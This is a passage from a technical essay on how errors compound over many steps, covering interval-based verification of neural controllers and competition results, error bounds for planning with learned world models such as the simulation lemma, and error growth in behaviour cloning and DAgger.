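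As in other chains whose bound grows exponentially, starting with a smaller error helps only a little. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) gives an example in which the only initial uncertainty is rounding error. Enclosing a single trajectory of a neural controller for 1,000 steps took at least 163 bits of precision, compared with the 53 bits of ordinary computer arithmetic.

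Boxes can also lose the link between a controller and the system it controls. Suppose a network returns the command u = −x and the next state is x + u/2, so the state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does u. An analysis that treats the two ranges as unrelated must allow x = 1 together with u = 1, which gives a bound of 1.5 on the next state. After 20 steps the bound is about 3,300, while the true state is within one millionth of zero. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) points out that the simplest way to analyze a neural controller has this flaw. Methods that preserve the link often need too much computation for large systems.

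### Interval bound propagation and its limits

The same loss occurs inside the network. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a box through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie within r of c, where c and r are lists with one number per input. If the layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds constants b, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. IBP then applies ReLU to the two ends of each range. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical even for large networks.

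Taking absolute values discards cancellation, and equivalent formulas can give different results. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) compares (x₁ + x₂)² with its expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², for inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 4, for the first version but −2 to 4 for the second, because it treats the three terms as unrelated.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that no choice of network avoids this loss completely. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, whose correct outputs are negative, positive and negative. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can give the right sign for every input less than 1 away from any of these points, but IBP cannot prove this for any ReLU network.

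A perfect classifier must output exactly 0 at −1 and 1, where the sign changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network gives the same output at two points, IBP's result for some input range strictly between them includes that output. Every perfect classifier therefore has an input range inside −1 to 1 on which the true output is always positive but IBP's result includes 0.

This theorem rules out a proof for all distances below 1 at once, but an earlier theorem by the same three researchers implies that some networks allow a proof for one distance below 1, such as 0.9. For networks with a single hidden layer, the limit is stricter. Suppose the points are 2 apart and the network's outputs at them alternate between exactly 1 and −1. IBP then cannot prove the signs within a distance α of every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, this means nine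 or more points.

Mirman and colleagues offer these limits as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary networks. The best certified networks of the time were provably robust on about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs, while ordinary networks classified more than 95 per cent correctly. The theorems are consistent with that gap but do not establish its cause, because they concern points on a line and require either the full distance or a single hidden layer.

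### Keeping the relations between variables

Tighter methods record how each quantity depends on earlier ones. A network can compute the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. IBP bounds each term by 1 and adds the bounds to get 2. The triangle relaxation encloses the graph of ReLU in the smallest possible triangle. For an input a between −1 and 1, this gives ReLU(a) ≤ (a + 1)/2. With a = x₁ − x₂, the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, so the bound falls to 1.5.

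Rewriting the network would not lower the triangle relaxation's bound to 1. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that a relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function. A relaxation that encloses several neurons together does reach 1, but it requires much more computation.

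Practical tools mostly use cheaper methods:

- **CROWN** places each ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards through the layers until the output lies between two linear functions of the input. It is looser than the triangle but fast on graphics processors.
- **Zonotopes** consist of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A tilted square is a zonotope with two vectors, so turning it adds no error, however many steps there are. But each ReLU whose input could have either sign adds another vector, and merging vectors to save computation adds error again.
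- **Taylor models** describe the motion by a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the remainder. Polynomials of higher degree are more accurate but have many more terms.

Exact enclosures have a similar problem. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact set grows with the number of ReLUs whose input could have either sign, counted over all layers and time steps. The method therefore represents only a limited number of these ReLUs exactly and encloses the rest in triangles.

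Another option is to enclose the set less often. Eight turns of the rotating square make a full circle, so a box drawn only after every eighth step does not grow. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) explains that analyzing several steps as one usually adds less uncertainty but scales badly. *TTT* (2024) automates the trade-off between computing time and tightness, and reaches the same error 20 to 70 per cent faster than earlier hand-tuned analyses.

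A further limit applies to every convex enclosure, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Boxes, triangles and zonotopes are all convex. If a controller steers some states to the left of a tree and others to the right, a convex enclosure of the positions also contains the tree between them. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that the resulting error in the bound has no upper limit across networks, even if a method finds the tightest convex enclosure of every layer. This also holds for methods that treat a fixed share of the layers together, even 99 per cent.

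The theorem shows that no single fixed convex relaxation gives exact bounds for every network. It does not establish how large the error is on networks that people use. It also does not apply when a tool can divide the inputs into parts. Mao and colleagues show that, with a suitable division, the same relaxation is exact on every part.

### Results from the verification competitions

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests the tools on networks in isolation. The leading entries combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound. When a bound is too loose, branch-and-bound picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately.

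One test set in the VNN-COMP verification competition comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and has 186 properties of networks with 300 neurons each. The original attempts to verify these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per property, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

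Smaller networks can be harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 80 per cent of the cases in a test of two CIFAR-100 classifiers, after the organizers had removed the easy images. It settled 38 of 60 cases in another set that deliberately included difficult ones. For traffic-sign networks with weights restricted to 1 and −1, it found violations of 36 of the 45 properties, but no tool proved any of the other nine.

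The proofs also depend on correct software. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. One long-term goal they name is to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

The neural-control category of ARCH-COMP, which Sasaki and colleagues report on, covers networks that run inside a control loop. These networks are much smaller, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach.

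| Task | State variables | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All four tools succeeded within 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 50 | CORA succeeded in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 30 | CORA succeeded in 412 s, CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA succeeded, but only for a smaller starting set |
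| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool succeeded |

The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent steps make the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded after cutting each starting variable's range to 40 per cent of its original size, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original starting set.

In the docking task, CORA's simulations look stable, but its enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, which allows higher speeds further from the target. The starting set also leaves very little room for error, since at its nearest and fastest corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach could prove the rule after halving the range of starting velocities.

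Sometimes the system really is unsafe. In VerticalCAS, one of nine small networks advises a pilot each second whether to climb or descend. If the aircraft starts by descending at 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it stays more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten steps. At 28.5 feet per second, simulations found a violation of that limit. The proofs assume a fixed rule for how sharply the pilot responds, so they do not cover every response the original problem allows.

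### Splitting the set and training for verification

Tools often divide the starting set and analyze each part separately. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 parts for the quadrotor. For x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², dividing the inputs into 1,024 small squares raises the computed lower bound from −2 to about −0.24, closer to the true minimum of 0.

Splitting the initial set gives smaller starting sets but does not change how fast each enclosure grows. For the rotating square, halving the width of the parts gains only two steps and requires four times as many parts, so gaining 20 steps takes about a million parts. With 12 state variables, halving every range once produces 4,096 parts. The method in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) divides the states again at every time step, which keeps the boxes small but requires repeated computation.

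Developers can also train the network so that the enclosures stay tight. For the robot that avoids an obstacle, Sasaki and colleagues compared a controller trained on individual states with one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds on the first controller and 2.3 seconds on the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

This kind of training still lowers the accuracy of image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 networks when every pixel value may change by up to 2/255. One network classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 per cent, compared with a record of 60.5 per cent in 2020. A wider network classified 85.4 per cent correctly, but only 60.3 per cent were certified, partly because 14 per cent of the cases exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds. When the permitted change was 8/255, the first design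 classified only 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent were certified.

### Proving safety for any number of steps

An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If such a set contains every starting state and no unsafe one, the system stays safe however many steps it takes. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set leads back into the set, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

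The disc whose edge passes through the rotating square's corners is invariant, because each turn maps the disc onto itself. No upright box is invariant under these turns, so the choice of shape matters. The contractions described earlier also have invariant sets. If each step halves the state and then adds a disturbance of at most 0.1, a state between −0.2 and 0.2 stays in that range forever. The bound of 0.2 is the ceiling ε/(1 − L) with ε = 0.1 and L = 0.5.

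The hard part is finding the set. It must contain every state that can follow from a state in it and exclude every unsafe state, and some systems that are safe for 50 steps have no such set. The one-step check must also hold everywhere in the set, including at states the system rarely visits. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) encloses the result of a step by passing boxes through a network layer by layer. This still loses precision inside the network, but the loss no longer accumulates over time.

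Current tools can complete such proofs for small systems. In one VNN-COMP test, tools check whether proposed invariant sets are valid for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding violations in the other six. Another test uses a Lyapunov function, a measure that must fall at every step, so that if it starts below a given value, it stays below it. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN and a tool called Vibecheck settled all 80 cases, with 68 proofs and 12 violations. No other tool proved any of them. This test simulates the quadrotor's motion with a second neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs do not cover that network's errors.

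## Planning many steps ahead with a learned model

Nobody has exact equations for how a cluttered kitchen changes as a robot acts in it, so the robot can plan with a world model instead. This is usually a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict the next state from the current state and an action. To predict several steps ahead, the robot feeds each predicted state back into the network with the next action. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout. In model-based planning, the robot simulates many action sequences this way and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

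In a common test called Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts one new latent state for every five actions. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines a planner that starts with 300 random sequences of 25 actions. The planner keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted outcomes are closest to an image of the goal, samples 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds, comparing 9,000 predicted outcomes in total.

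In a rollout, the model makes its first prediction from a real state and each later one from the state it just predicted. A predicted state may be impossible, such as one with an agent halfway inside a wall, and therefore unlike anything in the training data. Each step adds a new error and carries forward the earlier ones, as in the recurrence e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε.

### A bound on the error after n steps

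If the world is partly random, a model has to predict probabilities for the next state, and a bound needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance. If the predicted and true distributions are piles of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose a ball will certainly stop at a given spot. A model that predicts with certainty a spot 0.1 metres away has an error of 0.1 metres. A model that gives probability 0.9 to the right spot and 0.1 to a spot 2 metres away has an error of 0.2 metres.

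Suppose the model's prediction is within ε of the truth, in this distance, for every state and action. For any fixed sequence of n actions, the error of the n-step prediction is then at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

where L is the smaller of two Lipschitz constants, the model's and the real world's.

The proof adds one step at a time. After one step the error is at most ε by assumption. For n steps, the proof uses a hybrid forecast that follows the real world for n − 1 steps and the model for the last. The full model forecast and the hybrid start the last step e(n−1) apart and both take it with the model, so they end at most L·e(n−1) apart, where L is the model's constant. The hybrid and the real world start the last step in the same state, so they end at most ε apart. Adding the two distances gives e(n) ≤ L·e(n−1) + ε. A hybrid that follows the model first and the real world last gives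 the same inequality with the real world's constant, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two constants.

Training a model to have a small Lipschitz constant can prevent exponential growth, but a model that is smoother than the world has a larger one-step error. For example, if the real state doubles at every step and can start anywhere from −1 to 1, the two ends of that range are 4 apart after one step. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can put them at most 2 apart, so it is off by at least 1 at one end. Asadi and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained agents inside learned models of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. The agents performed best when the limit on the models' weights was intermediate.

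Like the bound from the basic recurrence, this one is exact for some systems and very loose for others. For example, when a robot on a grid moves up and its neighbour hits a wall, the distance between them can grow from 1 square to 2, so L is 2. With a per-step error of 0.01 squares, the bound exceeds 10 squares after ten steps, but the textbook grid in the paper is only four squares by three.

### The simulation lemma

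Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's 2002 simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted value without using a Lipschitz constant. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. Suppose the reward at each of H steps is between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are exact. Suppose also that the model's probability for any set of possible next states differs from the true probability by at most δ. The predicted value is then off by at most δH(H − 1)/2.

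If the model and the real world run side by side with δ = 0.01, their random draws can be matched so that both move to the same state at least 99 per cent of the time. By the union bound, the probability that they have separated after t steps is at most 0.01t. Once they have separated, the lemma allows for the largest possible loss of 1 unit of reward per step. Adding 0.01t over all H steps gives the quadratic bound. Errors in predicting the reward itself would add only a linear term.

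Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the lemma's usual bound counts some probability more than once, because two runs that have already separated cannot separate again. If the runs separate with probability at most δ at each step, the probability that they still agree after t steps is at least (1 − δ)^t, or 0.99^t when δ = 0.01. This gives a tighter bound on the error in total reward over H steps, H − (1 − (1 − δ)^H)/δ, which never exceeds the largest possible total reward.

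| Steps (H) | Largest possible total reward | Original bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113.4 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,247.5 | 400.7 |

The original bound becomes vacuous at step 201. No proof from the same assumptions can improve on the tight bound, because a two-state example reaches it. In the example's real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, the agent has a 0.01 probability per step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. A planner can lose up to twice the bound in reward, since the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

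The simulation lemma avoids exponential growth by ignoring the distance between states. Two states are either the same or different, and a difference cannot grow. This makes the lemma's assumption much harder to satisfy. If a model assigns probability 1 to a robot arm stopping at 1.000 metres and the arm stops at 1.001, δ is 1, and even the tight bound allows an error of H − 1 out of H. Under the Wasserstein distance, the same error is one millimetre, but the theorem's bound must allow for later steps magnifying it.

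### What the training loss controls

Model-based methods have a reputation for compounding errors. Jiang (2024) compares that reputation with this theory in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. As a share of the largest possible reward, the error bound in the simulation lemma grows only linearly with the horizon. Jiang calls this the best one can hope for in general from single-step data, and some popular methods without a world model have worse guarantees.

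Jiang suggests that the problem begins with the one-step error. Most developers train a deterministic model to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and actual next state. This can reduce the distance without making δ small, so the simulation lemma does not apply. For example, a model of a video game can get nearly every pixel right and still produce a screen the game could never show.

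A small distance is enough if the value computed in the learned model is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. But the value's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. If the reward has Lipschitz constant 1 and each step magnifies differences by up to a factor L > 1, the value's constant can be as large as 1 + L + … + L^(H−1).

Another approach, associated with the game-playing program MuZero, checks only whether the model predicts the right rewards for a sequence of actions. Jiang constructs a case in which a false model gets a lower loss than the true one. A coin toss decides whether the left or the right button gives a reward of 1, and the agent sees the result before pressing. In the false model, both buttons always give 0.5. Its expected loss is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the true model, whose simulated coin toss often differs from the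 real one. But the false model assigns the best policy a value of 0.5, when its true value is 1.

The loss can also fail without any randomness. In another of Jiang's examples, the false model predicts a reward of 100 for pressing "right" H times in a row, when the real reward is 0. It predicts the correct reward, 0 or 1, for every other sequence. If H is 30 and the training data come from random button presses, that sequence turns up about once in a billion attempts, but a planner that compares all sequences would choose it.

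### Why planners find the model's mistakes

A plan can look good because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, so picking the plan with the highest estimate favours both good plans and overestimated ones. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will then be too high by about 3.2 on average.

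Tian and colleagues measured this by carrying out the current plan after every round of the search. On the Wall task, with a world model called DINO-WM, 56 per cent of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this share was between 14 and 68 per cent in seven and at most 8 per cent in the other six.

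The failing plans resemble the adversarial perturbations that fool image classifiers. They are hard to detect because the planner selected them for their convincing predictions. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52 to 37 per cent, but some misleading plans on other tasks consisted entirely of ordinary actions in an unusual order.

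As a remedy, Tian and colleagues add a second, small network that uses two consecutive predicted states to estimate the sum of the five actions between them. The planner penalizes plans whose actions do not match this estimate. Success on Wall rose from 39 to 76 per cent, and planning time increased by at most 3.1 per cent across the models tested. Part of the problem on Wall came from position labels in the training data that did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82 per cent.

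*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable in worlds with finitely many states and actions. Apart from trivial cases, if a model's ranking of policies differs at all from their true ranking, the model ranks at least two policies in the wrong order. This holds for any set of policies that includes every slight variation on some policy, and even for the set of all nearly optimal policies.

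A developer can still limit the size of such a reversal. Planners often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives them an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). If δ is 0.01 and the developer tolerates reversals of up to 1 unit, the maximum reward for one step, the longest safe effective horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires reducing δ to 0.0001. This trade-off is exact because the result uses Lobel and Parr's tight bound.

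The theorem of Asadi, Misra and Littman and the simulation lemma both cover plans chosen by a search, provided that ε or δ is the largest error over all states and actions. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data instead. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that planning can lead the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large. Its method repeatedly adds the real outcomes of the planner's action sequences to the training data. This reduces ε in the states the planner tends to reach, but a new search may find large errors elsewhere.

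### Predicting several steps at once

Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a separate network for each number of steps up to H instead of feeding predicted states back into the model. The seventh network, for example, takes the real starting state and a list of seven actions, and directly predicts the state after the seventh action. The agent uses the intermediate predictions only to choose its next action.

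Their bound on the error in value has two terms. The first, C₁, combines the training error with the difficulty of generalizing from a limited set of recorded states. The second, C₂, reflects the difficulty of learning from action sequences. For a model that predicts one step at a time, the bound is

(C₁ + C₂)·H(H − 1)/2

and for the multi-step model it is

C₁(H − 1) + C₂·H(H − 1)/2

The first term therefore falls from quadratic to linear, but the second stays quadratic because the networks have to handle increasingly long action sequences. C₁ is typically larger than C₂, and at H = 8 its factor drops from 28 to 7, while the factor on C₂ remains 28.

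The comparison leaves out exponential growth. The quadratic bound for the one-step model relies on a lemma that holds only if steps do not magnify differences. The bound for the multi-step model assumes the same training error for all H networks. If every step can double a difference, the true eight-step function can magnify it 256-fold, and a network may fit that function much less accurately than it would fit the one-step function.

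In experiments with up to eight steps, Asadi, Kim and colleagues used the models to train agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Over 100 runs, agents with the multi-step model did as well as or better than those with the one-step model. On the landing task, the multi-step model's predictions were also more accurate at longer horizons. Training took H times as much computation, but total running time never doubled.

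*Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that accepts action sequences of different lengths. The model outperformed LeWM, a leading latent world model that predicts one step at a time, by 13 per cent on average. A similar approach works for text. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers planted a false fact in a model's description of a situation. The false fact persisted when the model fed its predicted states back in, but its effect faded when the model reasoned about the whole sequence instead.

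### Shorter rollouts, replanning and ensembles

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces n, the number of consecutive model steps, by starting many short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited. It then trains the policy on the results. If L is 1.1 and ε is 0.001, the bound on the prediction error is 0.006 after 5 steps and 1.16 after 50. The survey *World Models* (2026) credits this design with preventing errors from accumulating over long horizons.

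However, the starting states come from earlier policies, and a new policy may visit different ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a version of the simulation lemma with a separate term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Shorter rollouts do not remove this term. The agent also needs another way to estimate rewards after the rollout ends, and that estimate has its own errors.

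An agent that replans carries out only the first action or first few actions of its plan, observes the result and plans again, which resets the accumulated error, e(k), to the sensor error. Suppose deviations from a target double at every step and each one-step prediction is off by up to 0.1. A ten-step plan fixed in advance can miss the target by about 102. An agent that observes the state exactly after each step, and can correct any deviation it sees, never misses by more than 0.1. Replanning cannot help if the first action causes irreversible damage.

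Feedback also helps less if the agent looks only a few steps ahead. In the robot tasks of *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), feedback raised success from 23 to 30 per cent with five-step rollouts and from 36 to 52 per cent with thirty-step rollouts. Shorter rollouts tighten the error bound but can make the plan worse. A planner that used the real simulator, and therefore made no prediction errors, succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the target was 5 steps away but only 41 per cent when it was 20 steps away, with five-step rollouts in both cases.

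An ensemble consists of several models trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so a planner can avoid or penalize plans on which they differ. This lowers ε along the chosen plan, because the plan avoids states and actions where the error is probably large. It does not prove that ε is small, because all the models can have the same error. For example, the wrong position labels in the Wall data could cause the same error in every model trained on them.

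MBPO used five models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) considers this too few for long rollouts and uses 100. It also normalizes the numbers inside each network, which limits how far a single step can move the predicted state. The predicted state's distance from its starting point can therefore grow at most linearly with the number of steps, rather than exponentially, but a prediction within this limit can still be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews ensembles, cautious rollout lengths and other remedies, and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

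### How fast errors grow in current world models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show no single pattern of error growth. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave four types of world model ten real steps of a simulated process and had them predict the next 90. When they varied the length of the prediction on three representative tasks, the error grew exponentially for MoSim, which computes each state only from the one before it, and much more slowly for the other three. Yet MoSim had the lowest average error over 90 steps on three of the four physical motions in their main comparison. On one of them, its mean squared error was less than 1/9,000 of the next best model's. An error that grows exponentially from a very small ε can therefore stay below a larger one that hardly grows.

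A flat error curve can also be a sign that predictions have become generic. Li and colleagues suggest that the other models' predictions gradually stop depending on the particular situation and reflect what usually happens instead. For a spinning object, the error even fell with time, probably because the object came to rest. Friction makes the real process a contraction, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants.

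In models that work from camera images, error often grows gradually over the range tested. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a latent model's error as a percentage of the error from assuming that nothing moves. It was 6.6 per cent after one planner step, 9.0 after five, 15.2 after ten and 18.9 after fifteen. The absolute error probably grew faster, since the error from assuming that nothing moves usually grows with time too. In *Nano World Models* (2026), a model generated 46 frames of a shooting game from four real ones. The scene kept its layout, but details such as weapons slowly degraded. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026), however, reports that image quality deteriorates rapidly after tens of steps in video models that generate each frame from a short window of earlier ones.

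Better predictions do not always allow longer plans. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* found that, with five-step rollouts, the models could guide action choices only five to ten steps ahead. A predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but did not extend this range. Longer rollouts can help with training, however. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robot policies improved as the imagined rollouts grew from 10 to 25 to 50 steps.

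These curves cannot replace a worst-case bound in a safety argument, because they are mostly averages over recorded or randomly chosen actions, while a planner picks unusual ones. To guarantee that the predicted value of a 100-step plan is off by at most 1 unit of reward, the original simulation lemma requires δ to be about 0.0002 or less for every state and action. No test can confirm that δ is this small for every image a robot's camera might record.

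A more modest argument could rely on tests of the planner's final plans, which Tian and colleagues' method provides. In a maze task, the DINO-WM planner solved 50 problems at some point in its search and still solved all 50 at the end. If the problems are a random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that the planner's final plan fails on fewer than about 6 per cent of the problems it solves during its search. This figure applies only to similar problems and the same amount of search. On Wall, success with the same model and type of planner fell from 56 per cent to 28 per cent when only the number of search rounds changed.

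## Imitating an expert over a long task

A robot can also learn a task by copying an expert, without a world model or search. In behaviour cloning, a developer records the expert at work and trains a network to predict the expert's action from the current state. For a self-driving car, the recordings pair each camera image with the human driver's steering angle. The trained network, or learner, then drives on its own.

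When a learner trained on recordings of an expert driver steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the expert ever let it get. The recordings contain no images from that position, so the learner is more likely to make another mistake, which can take the car even further from anything in the data. By contrast, mislabelling one photograph doesn't make an image classifier more likely to mislabel the next.

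### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Suppose a task has H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

H²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner passes through the same states as the expert, so the measured ε applies. By the union bound, the probability of any mistake in H steps is at most Hε. After a mistake, the learner may be in states where nobody has measured its error, so the proof assumes the maximum cost of 1 per step, or at most H in total. Multiplying Hε by H gives the bound H²ε.

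With a per-step error rate of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, which is the worst possible cost, so it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 1 would require a per-step error rate of one in a million.

No proof from the same assumptions can give a tighter bound. A learner that always gets the first step wrong, but would match the expert in every later state on the expert's route, has an average error of 0.1 per cent. If that first mistake is irreversible, its total loss is the full 1,000. If each step instead has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an irreversible mistake, the expected loss is still about 368.

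A low error rate can also lead to many mistakes when a later slip can reverse an earlier one by chance. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula for the expected number of mistakes made by a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The formula gives 284 mistakes in 1,000 items at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. This happens, for example, if every item is a 0 or a 1 and should repeat the previous one. A slip then makes all later items wrong until a second slip corrects them.

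### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Expert recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because a good expert seldom makes one. One early remedy trained a separate network for each step, using the states that the networks for the earlier steps had reached. A task of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 networks. Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy in rounds:

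1. Record the expert and train a first learner.
2. Let the learner attempt the task and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new learner on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the learner that performs best in validation.

The bound for such a learner uses its error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself. It also needs a measure of how well the expert can recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra cost is then at most

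uHε

Like the proof for learned models, this proof uses hybrid runs, in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Going from an all-expert run to an all-learner run takes H such changes, and on average each adds at most uε to the expected cost.

If u is 1, an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps adds a cost of at most 1, about one step's worth. If the expert needs five costly steps to recover, the bound rises to 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, the expert's advice after that action helps very little, u is as large as H, and the bound returns to 1,000.

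The two values of ε also measure different things. In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the error of the best single policy on the states visited across all rounds, and that wider range of states may be harder for a network to learn. The guarantee also includes an additive constant, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to uH. In each round, the expert has to answer new questions and a half-trained learner has to act. Letting the learner act is harmless in a video game but may be dangerous on a road. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

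### When a longer task does no harm

For more than a decade, the gap between H²ε and uHε was the standard argument for keeping an expert available during training. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarizes the result as showing that the length of the task may have no adverse effect if the learner minimizes the log-loss. This is the usual training loss for language models, and it penalizes a learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action.

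Suppose, for example, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the developer has a list of a million candidate policies that includes the expert's. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in more than a share p of runs will match all of n complete demonstrations with probability at most (1 − p)^n. After 10,000 demonstrations, we can be 95 per cent confident that every candidate still matching all of them departs from the expert in fewer than 0.17 per cent of runs, however many steps each run has.

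Ross and Bagnell's proof starts from the error per step and multiplies it by H to cover a whole run. This is too pessimistic if the mistakes cluster in a few runs. The newer argument bounds the share of flawed runs directly, but it has conditions of its own:

- **One policy for all steps.** With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with H, and so the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to H.
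- **A limit on the total cost.** If the whole task simply succeeds or fails, the extra risk of failure is at most 0.17 per cent. If each of 1,000 steps can cost 1, the extra cost can be 1.7, and it grows linearly with H.
- **Exact matches.** The learner must be able to choose precisely the expert's action, as it can when the actions are chess moves or words.

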